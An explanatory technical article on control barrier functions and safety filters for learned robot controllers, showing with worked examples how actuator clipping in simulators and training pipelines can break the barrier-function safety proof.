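# Actuator limits in simulated learned controllers: how clipping affects barrier-function safety guarantees

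## Barrier functions, safety filters and actuator limits

A control barrier function is used in control theory to prove that an automatically controlled machine stays within a set of acceptable states, such as a car keeping a minimum following distance or an aircraft staying inside its flight envelope. Engineers also use it while the machine runs, as the core of a safety filter, a small program between the controller and the machine that changes a command only when the proof would otherwise fail. Such filters often accompany learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training, usually of a neural network, and is hard to prove anything about directly. The proof depends on the commands that the machine actually carries out. However, motors, brakes and rudders have limits, and software often enforces them by clipping, which replaces an out-of-range command with the nearest value within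 range, so the machine may carry out a different command from the one the proof covered.

### The car and the wall

Consider a car driving straight at a wall. Two numbers describe its state x, the distance d to the wall in metres and the speed v in metres per second. The command u is the acceleration, negative for braking. Leaving drag aside, d' = −v and v' = u, where the prime stands for the rate of change over time. This is a simple case of the control-affine system

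x' = f(x) + g(x)u,

in which f(x) is the motion of the state under a zero command and g(x) is the effect of each unit of command. For the car, f = (−v, 0) and g = (0, 1). "Affine" means that u enters only to the first power, which later keeps the filter's optimisation problem easy.

The admissible input set U contains the commands that the actuators can carry out. It is usually a box, with a lower and an upper bound for each actuator. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) shows that limits on how fast an actuator may move can be handled the same way, because over one sampling period they amount to a box around the previous command.

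The designer next declares which states are acceptable by choosing a function h and requiring h(x) ≥ 0. For the car, take

h = d − 1.8v,

which demands 1.8 seconds of driving time between the car and whatever is ahead of it. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use this rule for adaptive cruise control, and a wall is simply a lead car with speed zero. At 20 m/s the rule asks for 36 m. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 form the constraint set. Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025), in *Braking within Barriers*, choose that term with care, since a set that a user has defined need not be one in which any controller can keep the system.

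A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. In this field, proving that a controller is safe means proving that the constraint set, or some part of it, is forward invariant under that controller.

### The barrier inequality

The oldest result on invariance is Nagumo's theorem, from the 1940s. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes the theorem as showing that a safe set is invariant if and only if h is not decreasing anywhere on the set's boundary, where h = 0. However, a controller that reacts only at the boundary reacts late and abruptly. Some earlier work instead required h' ≥ 0 everywhere, which would prevent a car with a hundred metres to spare from ever using any of that margin.

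The modern condition lies between the two. It lets h fall, but more slowly the closer h is to zero:

h' ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. By the chain rule h' splits into a part that the command cannot touch, L_f h = ∇h·f, and a part proportional to the command, L_g h u, with L_g h = ∇h·g. Written out, this is the barrier inequality

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

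For the car, L_f h = −v and L_g h = −1.8. With α(h) = 0.5h, the inequality becomes −v − 1.8u ≥ −0.5(d − 1.8v), which sets an upper limit on the acceleration u. At 20 m/s and 100 m from the wall, h is 64 and the car may accelerate at up to 6.7 m/s². At the same speed, it must brake at no less than 4.4 m/s² when it is 60 m away, and at no less than 11.1 m/s² at 36 m, where h = 0.

If h starts positive and h' ≥ −0.5h at all times, h stays positive because h(t) cannot fall below h(0)e^(−0.5t), which never reaches zero. For example, a margin of 64 is still at least 8.6 after four seconds. For a general α, the condition h' ≥ −α(h) becomes h' ≥ 0 at h = 0, so h cannot be falling there. By Nagumo's theorem, h therefore stays non-negative. Outside the set, where h is negative, −α(h) is positive and the same inequality forces h to rise. Ames and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that this is useful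 in practice, since noise or model error may push a real system over the boundary and the controller then drives it back.

### The definition and the theorem

The inequality is useful only if some command satisfies it. A function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if there is an α such that, at every state of the set,

sup over u in U of [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x)).

The supremum is the largest value of h' that any admissible command can reach, so the definition compares that value with the minimum the inequality requires. The survey imposes the condition on a region D containing the set, and the guarantee that states outside the set return to it depends on the condition holding in the part of D outside the set.

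The invariance theorem then says that a controller that always satisfies the barrier inequality keeps the constraint set forward invariant. It holds under these conditions:

1. The model is right. The designer knows f and g, and the controller has the true state. Agrawal and Panagou (2021), in *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, state this outright. Both functions must also be locally Lipschitz, which means that near any state their values change at most in proportion to the change in the state.
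2. The function h is continuously differentiable, and its gradient does not vanish on the boundary.
3. The controller is regular. The command is a locally Lipschitz function of the state, so that each starting point leads to exactly one trajectory.
4. The command lies in U.
5. The command that the machine applies satisfies the barrier inequality, at every state of the set.
6. The system starts inside the set.

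Without the gradient condition, the barrier inequality does not guarantee safety. For example, if x' = −1 and h = x³, the inequality holds on the whole set x ≥ 0 with α(s) = 3s^(2/3), but the state still leaves the set at x = 0 because the gradient of h is zero there.

The theorem also assumes continuous time, whereas a digital controller holds each command for a sampling period. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) treats keeping the system safe under this holding as a separate problem.

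For actuator limits, the most important conditions are that the command lies in U and that the same command satisfies the barrier inequality.

### When the brakes are too weak

Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015) note in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* that without actuator limits (when U is the whole space), any h for which L_g h is nowhere zero is a CBF. This is because a large enough command can stop h from falling, however fast it is falling.

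Suppose the car's brakes can deliver at most 2.5 m/s², roughly the quarter of g that Agrawal and Panagou allow in their cruise-control example. On the boundary, the inequality requires braking at v/1.8, which exceeds this limit at speeds above 4.5 m/s. No choice of α helps, because α(0) is always zero. The headway rule is therefore a valid CBF for a car with unlimited brakes but not for this car, even though h, the road and the wall are the same.

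Agrawal and Panagou give an even smaller example. The system is x' = x + u with u between −1 and 1, and the constraint is x ≤ 2, so h = 2 − x. At x = 2, the rate of change of h is −2 − u, which is at most −1 for every allowed u, so the state leaves the safe set whatever the controller does. Without the limits on u, any u ≤ −2 would keep the state in the set.

The 2019 survey also proves a converse. If a set is compact (closed and bounded), the gradient of h does not vanish on its boundary, and some controller keeps it invariant, then h is a CBF on it. So when h fails the test for a bounded U, no controller within the actuator limits can keep such a set invariant, and the failure is not the fault of the filter or the particular controller. The remedy is an inner safe set, a smaller region that the actuators can keep invariant.

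Away from the boundary, the problem is harder to notice, because an admissible command can satisfy the inequality even when a crash is already certain. When the car is 70 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, h = 34. With α(h) = 0.5h, the inequality requires braking at only 1.7 m/s², well within the limit of 2.5 m/s². But even at that limit the car needs 80 m to stop, so with the brakes fully on it breaks the headway rule after about 2.8 seconds and hits the wall at about 7 m/s. Autenrieb and colleagues warn more generally that having an admissible command that satisfies the inequality at one state does not establish that there will be one at all later times. The definition of a CBF guards against this only because it requires such a command to exist at every state of the set.

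The problem appeared early in published simulations. In their 2016 paper, Ames and colleagues first designed the cruise controller for unlimited wheel force and started it at 18 m/s, 150 m behind a car travelling at 10 m/s. The controller kept the headway throughout, but the acceleration went outside the usual comfort limits because nothing in the optimisation restricted the force. The result therefore applied to a car with stronger actuators than the designers were willing to assume, and they then built a second barrier that accounts for the force limits.

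### Constraints that the command reaches late

The most obvious constraint for the car is d ≥ 0, which means that it does not hit the wall. If h = d, then h' = −v, which does not contain the acceleration command u. L_g h is therefore zero, and the barrier inequality places no condition on u. The command first appears in the second derivative, h'' = −u, so h has relative degree two. Most position constraints have relative degree two because forces change speeds first and positions afterwards.

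The usual solution is a higher-order barrier. Garg and colleagues start from ψ₀ = h, define ψ₁ = ψ₀' + α₁(ψ₀), and repeat the step until the next derivative contains the command. They then apply the barrier inequality to the last function in the chain. If all the functions start non-negative and the last one stays non-negative, the others do too, including h.

For the car one step is enough. With α₁(h) = γh,

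ψ₁ = γd − v,

and ψ₁ ≥ 0 means d ≥ v/γ. With γ = 1/1.8 per second this is the headway rule again. The starting condition limits the choice of γ: a car that begins 100 m away at 20 m/s needs γ of at least 0.2 per second, or it starts outside the set that the argument protects.

Because the construction leads back to the headway rule, it has the same problem with weak brakes. Ames and colleagues noted in 2016 that their construction for higher relative degree may fail when U is bounded, and they called designing barriers for that case an open question. Recent work on linear systems has made the question more precise. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) compares the range of commands that a higher-order barrier requires over a region with what the actuator can deliver. If the requirements are compatible with one another and the actuator is strong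 enough to meet them, the inequality has a solution everywhere in the region, but this does not prove that the trajectory stays there. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) combines a certificate for a region with a saturation-based filter and obtains the stronger result that the inequality has a solution at all later times.

### The filter behind the learned controller

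A learned controller maps the state, or sensor readings, to a command. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm adjusts the controller's network by trial and error to increase the reward it collects. Penalizing collisions makes them rarer but doesn't guarantee safety in states that never came up in training, and a network with many thousands of parameters is hard to prove safe by hand.

The filter avoids the need for one. It takes the learned controller's output as a nominal command u_nom and solves, at every step, the problem

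minimise ½‖u − u_nom‖² over u, subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

This is a quadratic program (QP), an optimisation problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints. The correction is the difference between its solution and u_nom. The theorem concerns only the command that reaches the machine, so the network can be opaque as long as its output is a sufficiently regular function of the state.

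Without input bounds the QP has a solution in closed form. Write a for L_g h(x) as a column vector and b for −L_f h(x) − α(h(x)), so that the barrier inequality reads a·u ≥ b. If u_nom satisfies it, the filter passes u_nom on unchanged. Otherwise the output is

u = u_nom + a(b − a·u_nom)/‖a‖²,

the shortest step to a command that satisfies the inequality. Xu and colleagues derive this for a nominal command of zero and prove that the result is locally Lipschitz wherever a ≠ 0. Suppose the network asks the car, at 20 m/s, to accelerate at 1 m/s². At 100 m from the wall the filter does nothing. At 60 m its output is −4.4 m/s², a correction of −5.4.

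The bounded version adds the condition that u lies in U. In return for respecting the limits it gives up two comforts. The 2016 paper concedes that the Lipschitz property is no longer assured once the bounds enter the QP. And the problem may have no solution. Autenrieb and colleagues give the exact test for a box: a solution exists if and only if

b ≤ Σ max(a_i u_min,i, a_i u_max,i),

where the right-hand side is the value of a·u with every actuator at its most helpful limit. For the car with limits of ±2.5 m/s² that value is 4.5. At 70 m b is 3 and the QP has a solution; at 60 m b is 8 and it has none. The car still needs some command at that moment, and many filters supply one through a slack variable, which permits a violation of the inequality at a price.

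### Clipping and saturation

A cheaper way to respect the limits is to leave them out of the QP and enforce them on its output. Clipping replaces each component of the command by the nearest value within its bounds:

clip(u_i) = min{u_max,i, max{u_min,i, u_i}}.

The clipping formula acts on each actuator separately and takes one line of code. Saturation is a state of the hardware, in which an actuator is at its limit and delivers less than commanded. Papers often write the formula as "sat(u)" and use the two words interchangeably, but clipping and saturation can each occur without the other. For example, software may clip a braking command to a comfort limit while the brakes still have force in reserve, and on ice the brakes may saturate at a command well below that limit.

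At 60 m from the wall, clipping changes the filter's command from −4.4 m/s² to −2.5 m/s². Clipped commands always lie in U, but the clipping formula does not include the barrier inequality, and here the clipped command violates it.

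## Where commands are limited in a simulated learned controller

Several operations, including clipping, change a command between the network and the wheels, and some of them come after the filter. The table follows the car's command through a typical simulation, again with the car 60 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, with limits of ±2.5 m/s². The simulation advances in 20-millisecond steps, and the designer has left the limits out of the filter's QP.

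| Step | What enters | What leaves | Can the filter take the limit into account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network | d = 60 m, v = 20 m/s | 0.424 | There is no limit here |
| Squashing with tanh | 0.424 | 0.40, always between −1 and 1 | This limit holds for the nominal command only |
| Scaling to physical units | 0.40 | 1.0 m/s² | There is no new limit, but the filter must use the same units |
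| Safety filter | 1.0 m/s² | −4.4 m/s² | Only if its QP includes −2.5 ≤ u ≤ 2.5 |
| Final clip | −4.4 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² | Only if its QP includes the same bounds |
| Actuator model (brakes with a lag of 0.2 s) | −2.5 m/s² | −0.24 m/s² by the end of the step | Only if f and g include the lag |
| Integration | The acceleration delivered | d = 59.6 m, v = 19.998 m/s | There is no limit here |

The last layer of a network can usually produce any number, so a later step has to bring it into range. Many designers apply tanh, a smooth function whose output always lies between −1 and 1, and multiply the result by the largest command. Others clip the network's output instead. Clipping happens often during training, because many algorithms try out alternatives by drawing each command at random from a bell curve around the network's output. If the car's bell curve is centred on 2 m/s² with a standard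 deviation of 1 m/s², nearly a third of the draws exceed 2.5 m/s².

Neither method limits the filter's output, because the filter adds its correction afterwards. In the table, the nominal command is well within range, but the filtered command is far outside it.

Scaling commands can cause unit errors. Gymnasium, the most common Python interface between learning algorithms and simulated tasks, lets programmers add wrappers that change commands before they reach the task. The Farama Foundation's *Action Wrappers* page demonstrates one, RescaleAction, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with three motors that each accept commands from −1 to 1. With the example's settings, a command of 0.5 to the second motor means full power. A filter outside the wrapper that treats 0.5 as half power gets both the power and L_g h wrong by a factor of two.

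The filter and the motors may act on different commands. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) trains a simulated humanoid robot whose network sets target angles for twelve leg joints 50 times a second, so each set of targets lasts for four 5-millisecond physics steps. For obstacle avoidance, however, the barrier inequality applies to the horizontal velocity of the robot's body. It does not include a torque limit at the knee, so the designer would have to work out how such a limit affects the body's velocity.

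### Limit settings in simulators and libraries

Gymnasium's pendulum is a standard exercise in which a motor swings a rod upright. The Farama Foundation's *Pendulum* page gives a torque range of −2 to 2 N·m and a speed range of −8 to 8 rad/s, but it does not explain what happens to a torque of 3 N·m. A test from OpenAI Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, gives the expected behaviour. In the copy that Qodo's *Validating Action Space Dimensions and Boundaries in OpenAI Gym* reproduces, the test adds 100 to one upper bound at a time, or subtracts 100 from a lower one, and checks that the task responds exactly as it would to the bound itself. A command of 102 N·m would therefore have the same effect as a command of 2 N·m, and the test does not require a warning. For tasks where the command is a choice from a list, a companion test requires an out-of-range choice to raise an error.

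The reward may not reflect the excess either. The pendulum's reward includes a penalty of 0.001 times the square of the torque, which would be 10 for a torque of 100 N·m. But a version of the pendulum in PyTorch's documentation clips the torque before computing the reward, so the penalty never exceeds 0.004.

Gymnasium also offers a wrapper called ClipAction, which clips commands to the allowed range. For Hopper's three motors, it turns commands of 5, −2 and 0 into 1, −1 and 0. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.clip_action* page shows an earlier version, which clips with a single function call and gives no warning. That version reported the range of allowed commands as −1 to 1. Since version 1.0.0, the wrapper has reported it as minus infinity to infinity, because the wrapper accepts any number. A filter that reads its bounds from the wrapped task will therefore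 find none, and its QP will have no input limits even though the motors still do.

Clipping code can easily warn when a command is out of range. The clipping wrapper in PettingZoo, a library for tasks with several agents, logs such a warning, as the Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.utils.wrappers.clip_out_of_bounds* page shows. It also reports an error if a command is not a number. Such a log would be useful for a safety filter because each warning marks a moment when the applied command differed from the filtered one and may have violated the barrier inequality.

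Many robot simulations run on the physics engine MuJoCo, which can limit an actuator in two places. Comments in Debian's *MjActuator.cs*, a file from an older MuJoCo release, describe one switch that turns on clipping of the control input to a range called ctrlrange, and another that turns on clipping of the resulting force to a range called forcerange. The difference matters when the control input is a target angle. Suppose the actuator pulls towards its target with 100 N·m per radian and the joint is half a radian away. The computed torque is 50 N·m, but a force range of ±20 N·m cuts it to 20 N·m, even though the target angle is within ctrlrange. A filter that checks only the control input will not detect that the force was clipped.

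In mjlab, a robot-learning library built on MuJoCo, the built-in position actuator has no force limit unless the user sets one. A filter tested on a simulated robot without a force limit may look better than it would on a real robot, because the simulated motors deliver any force the filter requires.

Software errors can also change the limits. llinauer, in *[Bug Report] Sb3VecEnvWrapper overwrites action_space*, reports one in the code that connects Isaac Lab, Nvidia's robot-learning framework, to the learning library Stable-Baselines3. The code was meant to replace the range of allowed commands only if the task had not set one, but a faulty comparison made it replace every range with −100 to 100. If the true range was −1 to 1, a filter that read the new range would use motor limits a hundred times too high.

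### What a fixed clip leaves out

A fixed range is a crude model of an electric motor, because the available torque depends on speed. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply. A technical note for MuJoCo gives the torque of a direct-current motor as

τ = clip((K/R)(V − Kω), ±K·i_max),

where V is the applied voltage, ω the motor's speed, R the resistance of its windings, i_max the largest current it may carry, and K a constant that relates current to torque.

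In a motor with K = 0.1 N·m per ampere, R = 0.5 ohms and a 24-volt supply, a current limit of 20 amperes caps the torque at 2 N·m, the same as for the pendulum. When accelerating, the motor can deliver this torque at speeds up to 140 rad/s, but only 0.8 N·m at 200 rad/s and none at 240 rad/s. When braking, the motor's own voltage adds to the supply, so the full 2 N·m is available at any speed. A fixed clip at ±2 N·m is therefore accurate for a correction that slows a joint down, but it overestimates the torque available to speed up a joint that is already moving fast, such as when swinging a leg forward to stop a fall.

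Heat reduces the available torque further. If the windings warm up by about 75 °C, their resistance rises by roughly 30 per cent. The motor then delivers its full torque only up to 110 rad/s, and at 200 rad/s it can produce about 0.6 N·m. The limits therefore depend on how the motor has been used over the last few minutes, which a filter that uses only the robot's position and speed cannot take into account.

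Actuators also take time to respond. If the car's braking can change by at most 10 m/s² per second, it takes a quarter of a second to go from zero to full, and a car moving at 20 m/s travels about 5 m in that time. In the box form that Autenrieb and colleagues use, this rate limit lets the command change by at most 0.2 m/s² in each 20-millisecond step. A box limit alone can't model a lag or a delay, because the force on the machine then depends partly on earlier commands. The model must also store those commands, or the actuator's present force, as part of the state.

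Simulators have started to include these effects. Version 3.7.0 of MuJoCo added a direct-current motor with optional electrical dynamics, friction, and a resistance that varies with temperature, according to MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026). mjlab has a motor whose torque limit depends on speed, and an example in its release notes delays each command by 2 to 5 steps, or 10 to 25 milliseconds if a step lasts 5 milliseconds. *Add dcmotor and remotized actuators* (jvonmuralt, 2026) added a similar motor to the Newton physics project, along with an actuator whose torque limit changes with the joint's angle. This actuator suits robots in which a motor elsewhere in the body drives the joint through a linkage.

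A more detailed actuator model makes the simulation more realistic but does not change the filter. If the filter still assumes a fixed range, the better model only reveals the difference between filtered and delivered commands in simulation instead of on the hardware.

### Proposed and applied commands in training

Clipping and filtering also affect what the network learns. Many algorithms for continuous commands train an actor, which outputs a command, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. Training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate, so what the actor learns can depend on whether the critic was trained on the actor's original command or the one the machine applied.

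A wrapper such as ClipAction passes the clipped command to the simulation but does not return it to the learning algorithm. Unless the programmer adds code to retrieve it, the algorithm records the unclipped command. This is consistent, since the algorithm can treat clipping as part of the simulated world, but it produces a critic with flat regions. If a pendulum's torque is clipped at 2 N·m, a command of 3 N·m has the same effect as a command of 2 N·m, so an accurate critic gives both the same value and the actor gets no signal to return to the allowed range.

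Recording the applied command avoids flat regions in the critic, because the critic then evaluates only commands that the machine can carry out. However, the training signal must pass back through the clip to reach the actor, and the clip's derivative is zero beyond the limit, so no signal gets through there. Squashing the command with tanh keeps the derivative above zero but still weakens the signal near the limits. At a network output of 3, the derivative of tanh is about 0.01.

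Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analyse the same problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, for filters that replace an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. They call it action aliasing, meaning that many proposed commands result in the same applied command and therefore the same reward. At 70 m from the wall, the filter allows at most −1.7 m/s², so it replaces proposals of 1 and 2.5 m/s² with −1.7 m/s².

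Clipping to a box replaces a proposed command with the nearest allowed one, so the analysis covers it too. If two actuators each have limits of ±1, a proposal of (3, 0.2) becomes (1, 0.2), and the learner loses the signal for the first actuator only. A proposal of (3, 4) becomes (1, 1), and the learner loses the signal for both.

Putting a clip after a filter can remove the network's influence entirely. At 60 m, the filter turns every proposal within the car's limits of −2.5 and 2.5 into −4.4, which the clip then changes to −2.5. Markgraf and colleagues avoid this combination by projecting only onto admissible commands, and they assume that a safe one always exists.

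They mainly ask whether to treat the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy. If it is part of the environment, the critic rates proposed commands. If it is part of the policy, the critic rates applied commands and the training signal passes back through the filter. Both arrangements have the same optimum in principle. They prove that the two produce identical training updates for algorithms that draw commands at random and whose critic rates only states. Experiments with one such algorithm, A2C, matched this result.

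The results differed for TD3, an algorithm whose actor gives a single command for each state. Markgraf and colleagues trained it seven times per arrangement on each of four tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor drone, managing a building's energy use, and steering a point around obstacles. Treating the filter as part of the environment gave clearly better results on every task except the pendulum, where the two arrangements performed similarly. With the filter inside the policy, several runs did not converge. The researchers attribute the difference to errors in the critic. A learned critic is rarely perfectly flat, and its errors may leave some slope for the actor to follow, whereas the derivative of the projection is exactly zero in the lost direction.

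A common remedy is to penalise the correction by subtracting w‖u − u_safe‖² from the reward, where u is the proposal, u_safe the command the filter applies, and w a weight. At 70 m, with w = 0.1, the penalty is 0.71 for a proposal of 1 m/s² and 1.74 for a proposal of 2.5 m/s², so the critic can again assign them different values. When the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward leaves the derivative at zero. Markgraf and colleagues tried two alternatives, adding the penalty directly to the actor's training objective and training a second critic to predict future penalties. On each task, at least one of these matched or outperformed the environment version with its penalty, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. Large weights also worsened the environment version's performance on the pendulum, and all the penalties slightly reduced A2C's performance on the obstacle task.

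A safety filter need not lower the best performance a controller can reach. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a perfect filter, which changes only commands that would take the system out of the largest set of states in which some controller can keep it safe. A policy that is optimal in the filtered simulation earns as much reward as the best safe policy, provided that the same filter stays in place after training. The theorem does not guarantee fast learning. It also requires every command that leaves the filter to be safe when applied, and clipping a command after the filter can break that condition.

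### CBF-RL

Yang and colleagues, by contrast, use the filter during training so that the robot doesn't need it afterwards, because a filter at run time needs reliable estimates of the robot's state and a humanoid's sensors are noisy.

Their filter uses the closed-form solution of the QP, which is fast enough for the 4,096 copies of the simulation they run in parallel. They define the barrier for unlimited commands, and their proof covers a simple model in which the command is the robot's velocity. In that model, they show that a filter designed for continuous time also works in discrete steps, up to an error that shrinks with the step size. The proof does not cover commands that clipping or a motor changes after the filter.

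At every training step the robot carries out the filtered command, and the reward includes the extra term

r_cbf = min(a·u − b, 0) + exp(−‖u − u_safe‖²/σ²) − 1.

As in the closed-form filter, the barrier inequality is a·u ≥ b. The first part of the reward measures how far the network's proposal u falls short of it. The second part is zero when the filter makes no correction and approaches −1 as the correction grows, and σ sets how quickly. Suppose a robot is half a metre from an obstacle and the network proposes moving towards it at 1 m/s. With α(h) = h, the barrier inequality allows 0.5 m/s, so the first part is −0.5. With σ = 0.5, the value used in the navigation task, the second part is −0.63. That task multiplies the sum by 100, so the proposal lowers the reward by 113 points even though the filter prevents the collision. By comparison, a step straight towards the goal at full speed adds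 about 20.

The researchers tested this on a task where a point must reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They trained policies with the filter, with the extra reward, with both and with neither, and counted successes in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with the filter at run time | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
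| Reward only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

When tested without the filter, the policy that had trained with only the filter did worse than a policy that had never had one. This fits the account of action aliasing, because the filter had hidden the consequences of unsafe proposals throughout training. Without the filter, the reward term accounted for most of the success. The difference between 92.7 and 91.9 per cent could be due to chance. When the researchers added random disturbances to the motion, the gap grew to 91.7 against 87.6 per cent, which is better evidence that training with the filter also helps.

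Removing the filter lowers the success rate from 99.0 to 92.7 per cent. The invariance theorem also no longer applies, since nothing ensures that the network's own commands satisfy the barrier inequality. The approach makes most sense where a run-time filter would be unreliable.

Yang and colleagues also tried the method on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, without further training. The robot avoided obstacles even when its velocity command pointed straight at them, and it climbed steps 30 cm high. With a policy trained without the barrier terms, it caught its feet on these steps and stumbled. The comparison varied the barrier terms but not the motor model, so it does not show how much a more realistic motor model would help a policy trained in simulation work on hardware.

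## How clipping breaks the barrier inequality

With the car 60 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, the barrier inequality a·u ≥ b requires a·u to be at least 8, but the clipped command of −2.5 m/s² gives only 4.5. This shortfall of 3.5 is the deficit,

D = max{0, b − a·u},

where u is the command actually applied. Autenrieb and colleagues use the difference b − a·u inside their filter for machines with several actuators, as the amount that the actuators still below their limits have to make up. Calculated after the final clip, it measures how badly the applied command violates the inequality.

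A clip can change a command greatly without causing a deficit. Suppose a network with no tanh on its output proposes 5 m/s² when the car is 100 m from the wall. The barrier inequality allows up to 6.7 m/s², so the filter does not change the command, and the clip then halves it to 2.5 m/s². The lower acceleration still satisfies the inequality, so the deficit is zero. A simulation that logs every clipped command will therefore record many harmless events. Logging only nonzero deficits records just the steps at which the applied command violates the inequality.

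### The step of the proof that fails

Substituting the definition of b into h' = L_f h + a·u gives

h' = −α(h) − (b − a·u).

When the deficit is zero, the bracket is zero or negative, so h' ≥ −α(h). The proof compares h with a function y that starts at the same value and falls at the fastest rate the inequality allows, y' = −α(y). Since y never drops below zero and h never drops below y, h stays non-negative. When the deficit is positive, the equation becomes h' = −α(h) − D. Then h falls faster than the inequality allows and can drop below y, so y staying non-negative no longer guarantees that h does.

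For the car at 60 m with the brakes fully on, h = 24 − 15.5t + 1.25t², which reaches zero after 1.8 seconds. The comparison function, 24e^(−0.5t), is still 9.7 at that point. The deficit has grown from 3.5 to 11, because the inequality requires harder braking as h shrinks and the brakes are already at their limit.

On the boundary, α(h) is zero, so a positive deficit there is the rate at which h falls below zero. By Nagumo's theorem, the clipped controller therefore keeps the constraint set invariant only if its deficit is zero everywhere on the boundary. A positive deficit at a single boundary state disproves invariance, even if a particular simulated run never reaches that state.

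If the state is inside the safe set, a deficit removes the proof of safety, but the state may still stay in the set. An example in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* has a point moving along a line, with position p, velocity v and an acceleration command u between −2 and 2. One of its barriers is h = p + v + 1, with α(h) = h. At p = 2 and v = −2.8, h is 0.2 and the inequality requires u ≥ 2.6, so clipping to 2 leaves a deficit of 0.6. With the command held at 2, the velocity rises, and after about 0.38 time units the required command is back within the limits. By then h has fallen to 0.04, but the state has not left the set.

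How long a deficit lasts also matters. Autenrieb and colleagues prove invariance for a trajectory on which the inequality holds at almost every time, which permits violations at isolated instants. But a digital controller holds each command for a whole sampling period, so even one step that violates the inequality lasts too long for the proof to apply.

The other conditions of the invariance theorem survive clipping. For any two commands,

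|clip(u₁) − clip(u₂)| ≤ |u₁ − u₂|,

since moving two numbers to the nearest points of an interval never pushes them further apart. Clipping a locally Lipschitz controller therefore gives another locally Lipschitz controller, and each starting point still leads to exactly one trajectory. The clipped command lies in U by construction. Clipping has no effect on the model, on the gradient of h or on the starting state. The only condition it can break is that the applied command satisfies the barrier inequality.

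### Clipping the filter's total output

With a single actuator, clipping the filter's output breaks the barrier condition only when no command within the actuator's limits could have satisfied it. The command u is a single number, so each barrier inequality a·u ≥ b with a ≠ 0 sets a lower limit on u if a is positive and an upper limit if a is negative. Several barriers leave an interval K of acceptable commands, which may be unbounded on one side. The filter's output, u_f, lies in K.

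Suppose that K and U have at least one command w in common. If u_f is within U, the clip leaves it unchanged. If u_f is above u_max, the clip returns u_max. Since w is at most u_max, u_max lies between w and u_f. Both are in K, and K is an interval, so u_max is also in K. The same argument works in reverse when u_f is below u_min. The argument does not depend on how the filter found u_f, so it also covers filters that do not solve a QP.

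The clipped command also solves the QP with the limits included. For one actuator, *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* gives the solution of this bounded QP as the point in the intersection of K and U nearest to the nominal command. Filtering first and then clipping gives the same point. In the paper's simulation of a two-wheeled balancing robot, this formula matched a numerical solver to within rounding error at all 8,001 steps and took 11 microseconds per step, compared with 267 for the solver. The paper also proves that the result is locally Lipschitz as long as the coefficients a stay away from zero, because the maximum or minimum of two Lipschitz functions is also Lipschitz. The loss of regularity that Ames and colleagues conceded for bounded QPs in general therefore does not occur here.

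At one moment in the robot's simulation, K and U barely overlapped. One motor had to keep both the robot's position and its lean angle within limits. During a strong disturbance, the barriers required a torque between 1.173 and 1.606 N·m, and the motor could deliver at most 1.18 N·m. The filter raised the nominal command from 0.767 to 1.173 N·m. If the motor had been limited to 1.17 N·m, K and U would not have overlapped, and clipping would have returned 1.17 N·m, leaving a small positive deficit.

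In that situation, the clip returns the limit nearest to K, which with one barrier is the command with the smallest possible deficit at that moment. Putting the limits inside the QP would not make a safe command available. The main practical difference is that the solver would report that the QP has no solution, whereas the clip applies full effort without any warning.

When a one-actuator system has a positive deficit even after its total command is clipped, the problem is h, which together with α requires more than the actuator can deliver at that state. *Analytical Construction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Simultaneous State and Input Constraints* (2024) observes that much of the earlier literature assumed, explicitly or implicitly, that the system had enough control authority to carry out any command the filter might issue.

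An experiment without clipping supports this diagnosis, although it used a machine with four inputs. In *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Liu, Liu and Dolan (2022) simulated a quadcopter balancing a pendulum and included the input limits in the QP. They use "saturation" for a state where no admissible command satisfies the barrier condition, whether or not the actuators are at their limits. With a hand-designed barrier, about 21 per cent of the boundary states they tested were saturated in this sense, and about 20 per cent of the simulated runs became unsafe. The failure rate hardly changed across three different nominal controllers. With a barrier trained to respect the limits, 1 per cent of boundary states were saturated, and at least 99 per cent of runs stayed safe.

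### Clipping the correction alone

The one-input result applies to the total command. Some designs add the filter's correction to the nominal command as a separate signal. A designer might give that signal the same limits as the actuator, or limit it to restrict how strongly the filter can override the network. Either limit can cause the machine to receive an unsafe command when a safe one was available.

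Suppose an actuator has limits of ±2 and the barrier inequality requires u ≤ −1.8 in the current state. If the network proposes 1.5, the filter adds a correction of −3.3 to reach −1.8, which the actuator could deliver. Clipping the correction to ±2 leaves −2, so the machine receives 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which violates the inequality.

| Nominal command | Correction | Applied after clipping the total | Applied after clipping the correction |
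|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| 0.2 | −2.0 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| 1.5 | −3.3 | −1.8 | −0.5 |
| 2.0 | −3.8 | −1.8 | 0.0 |

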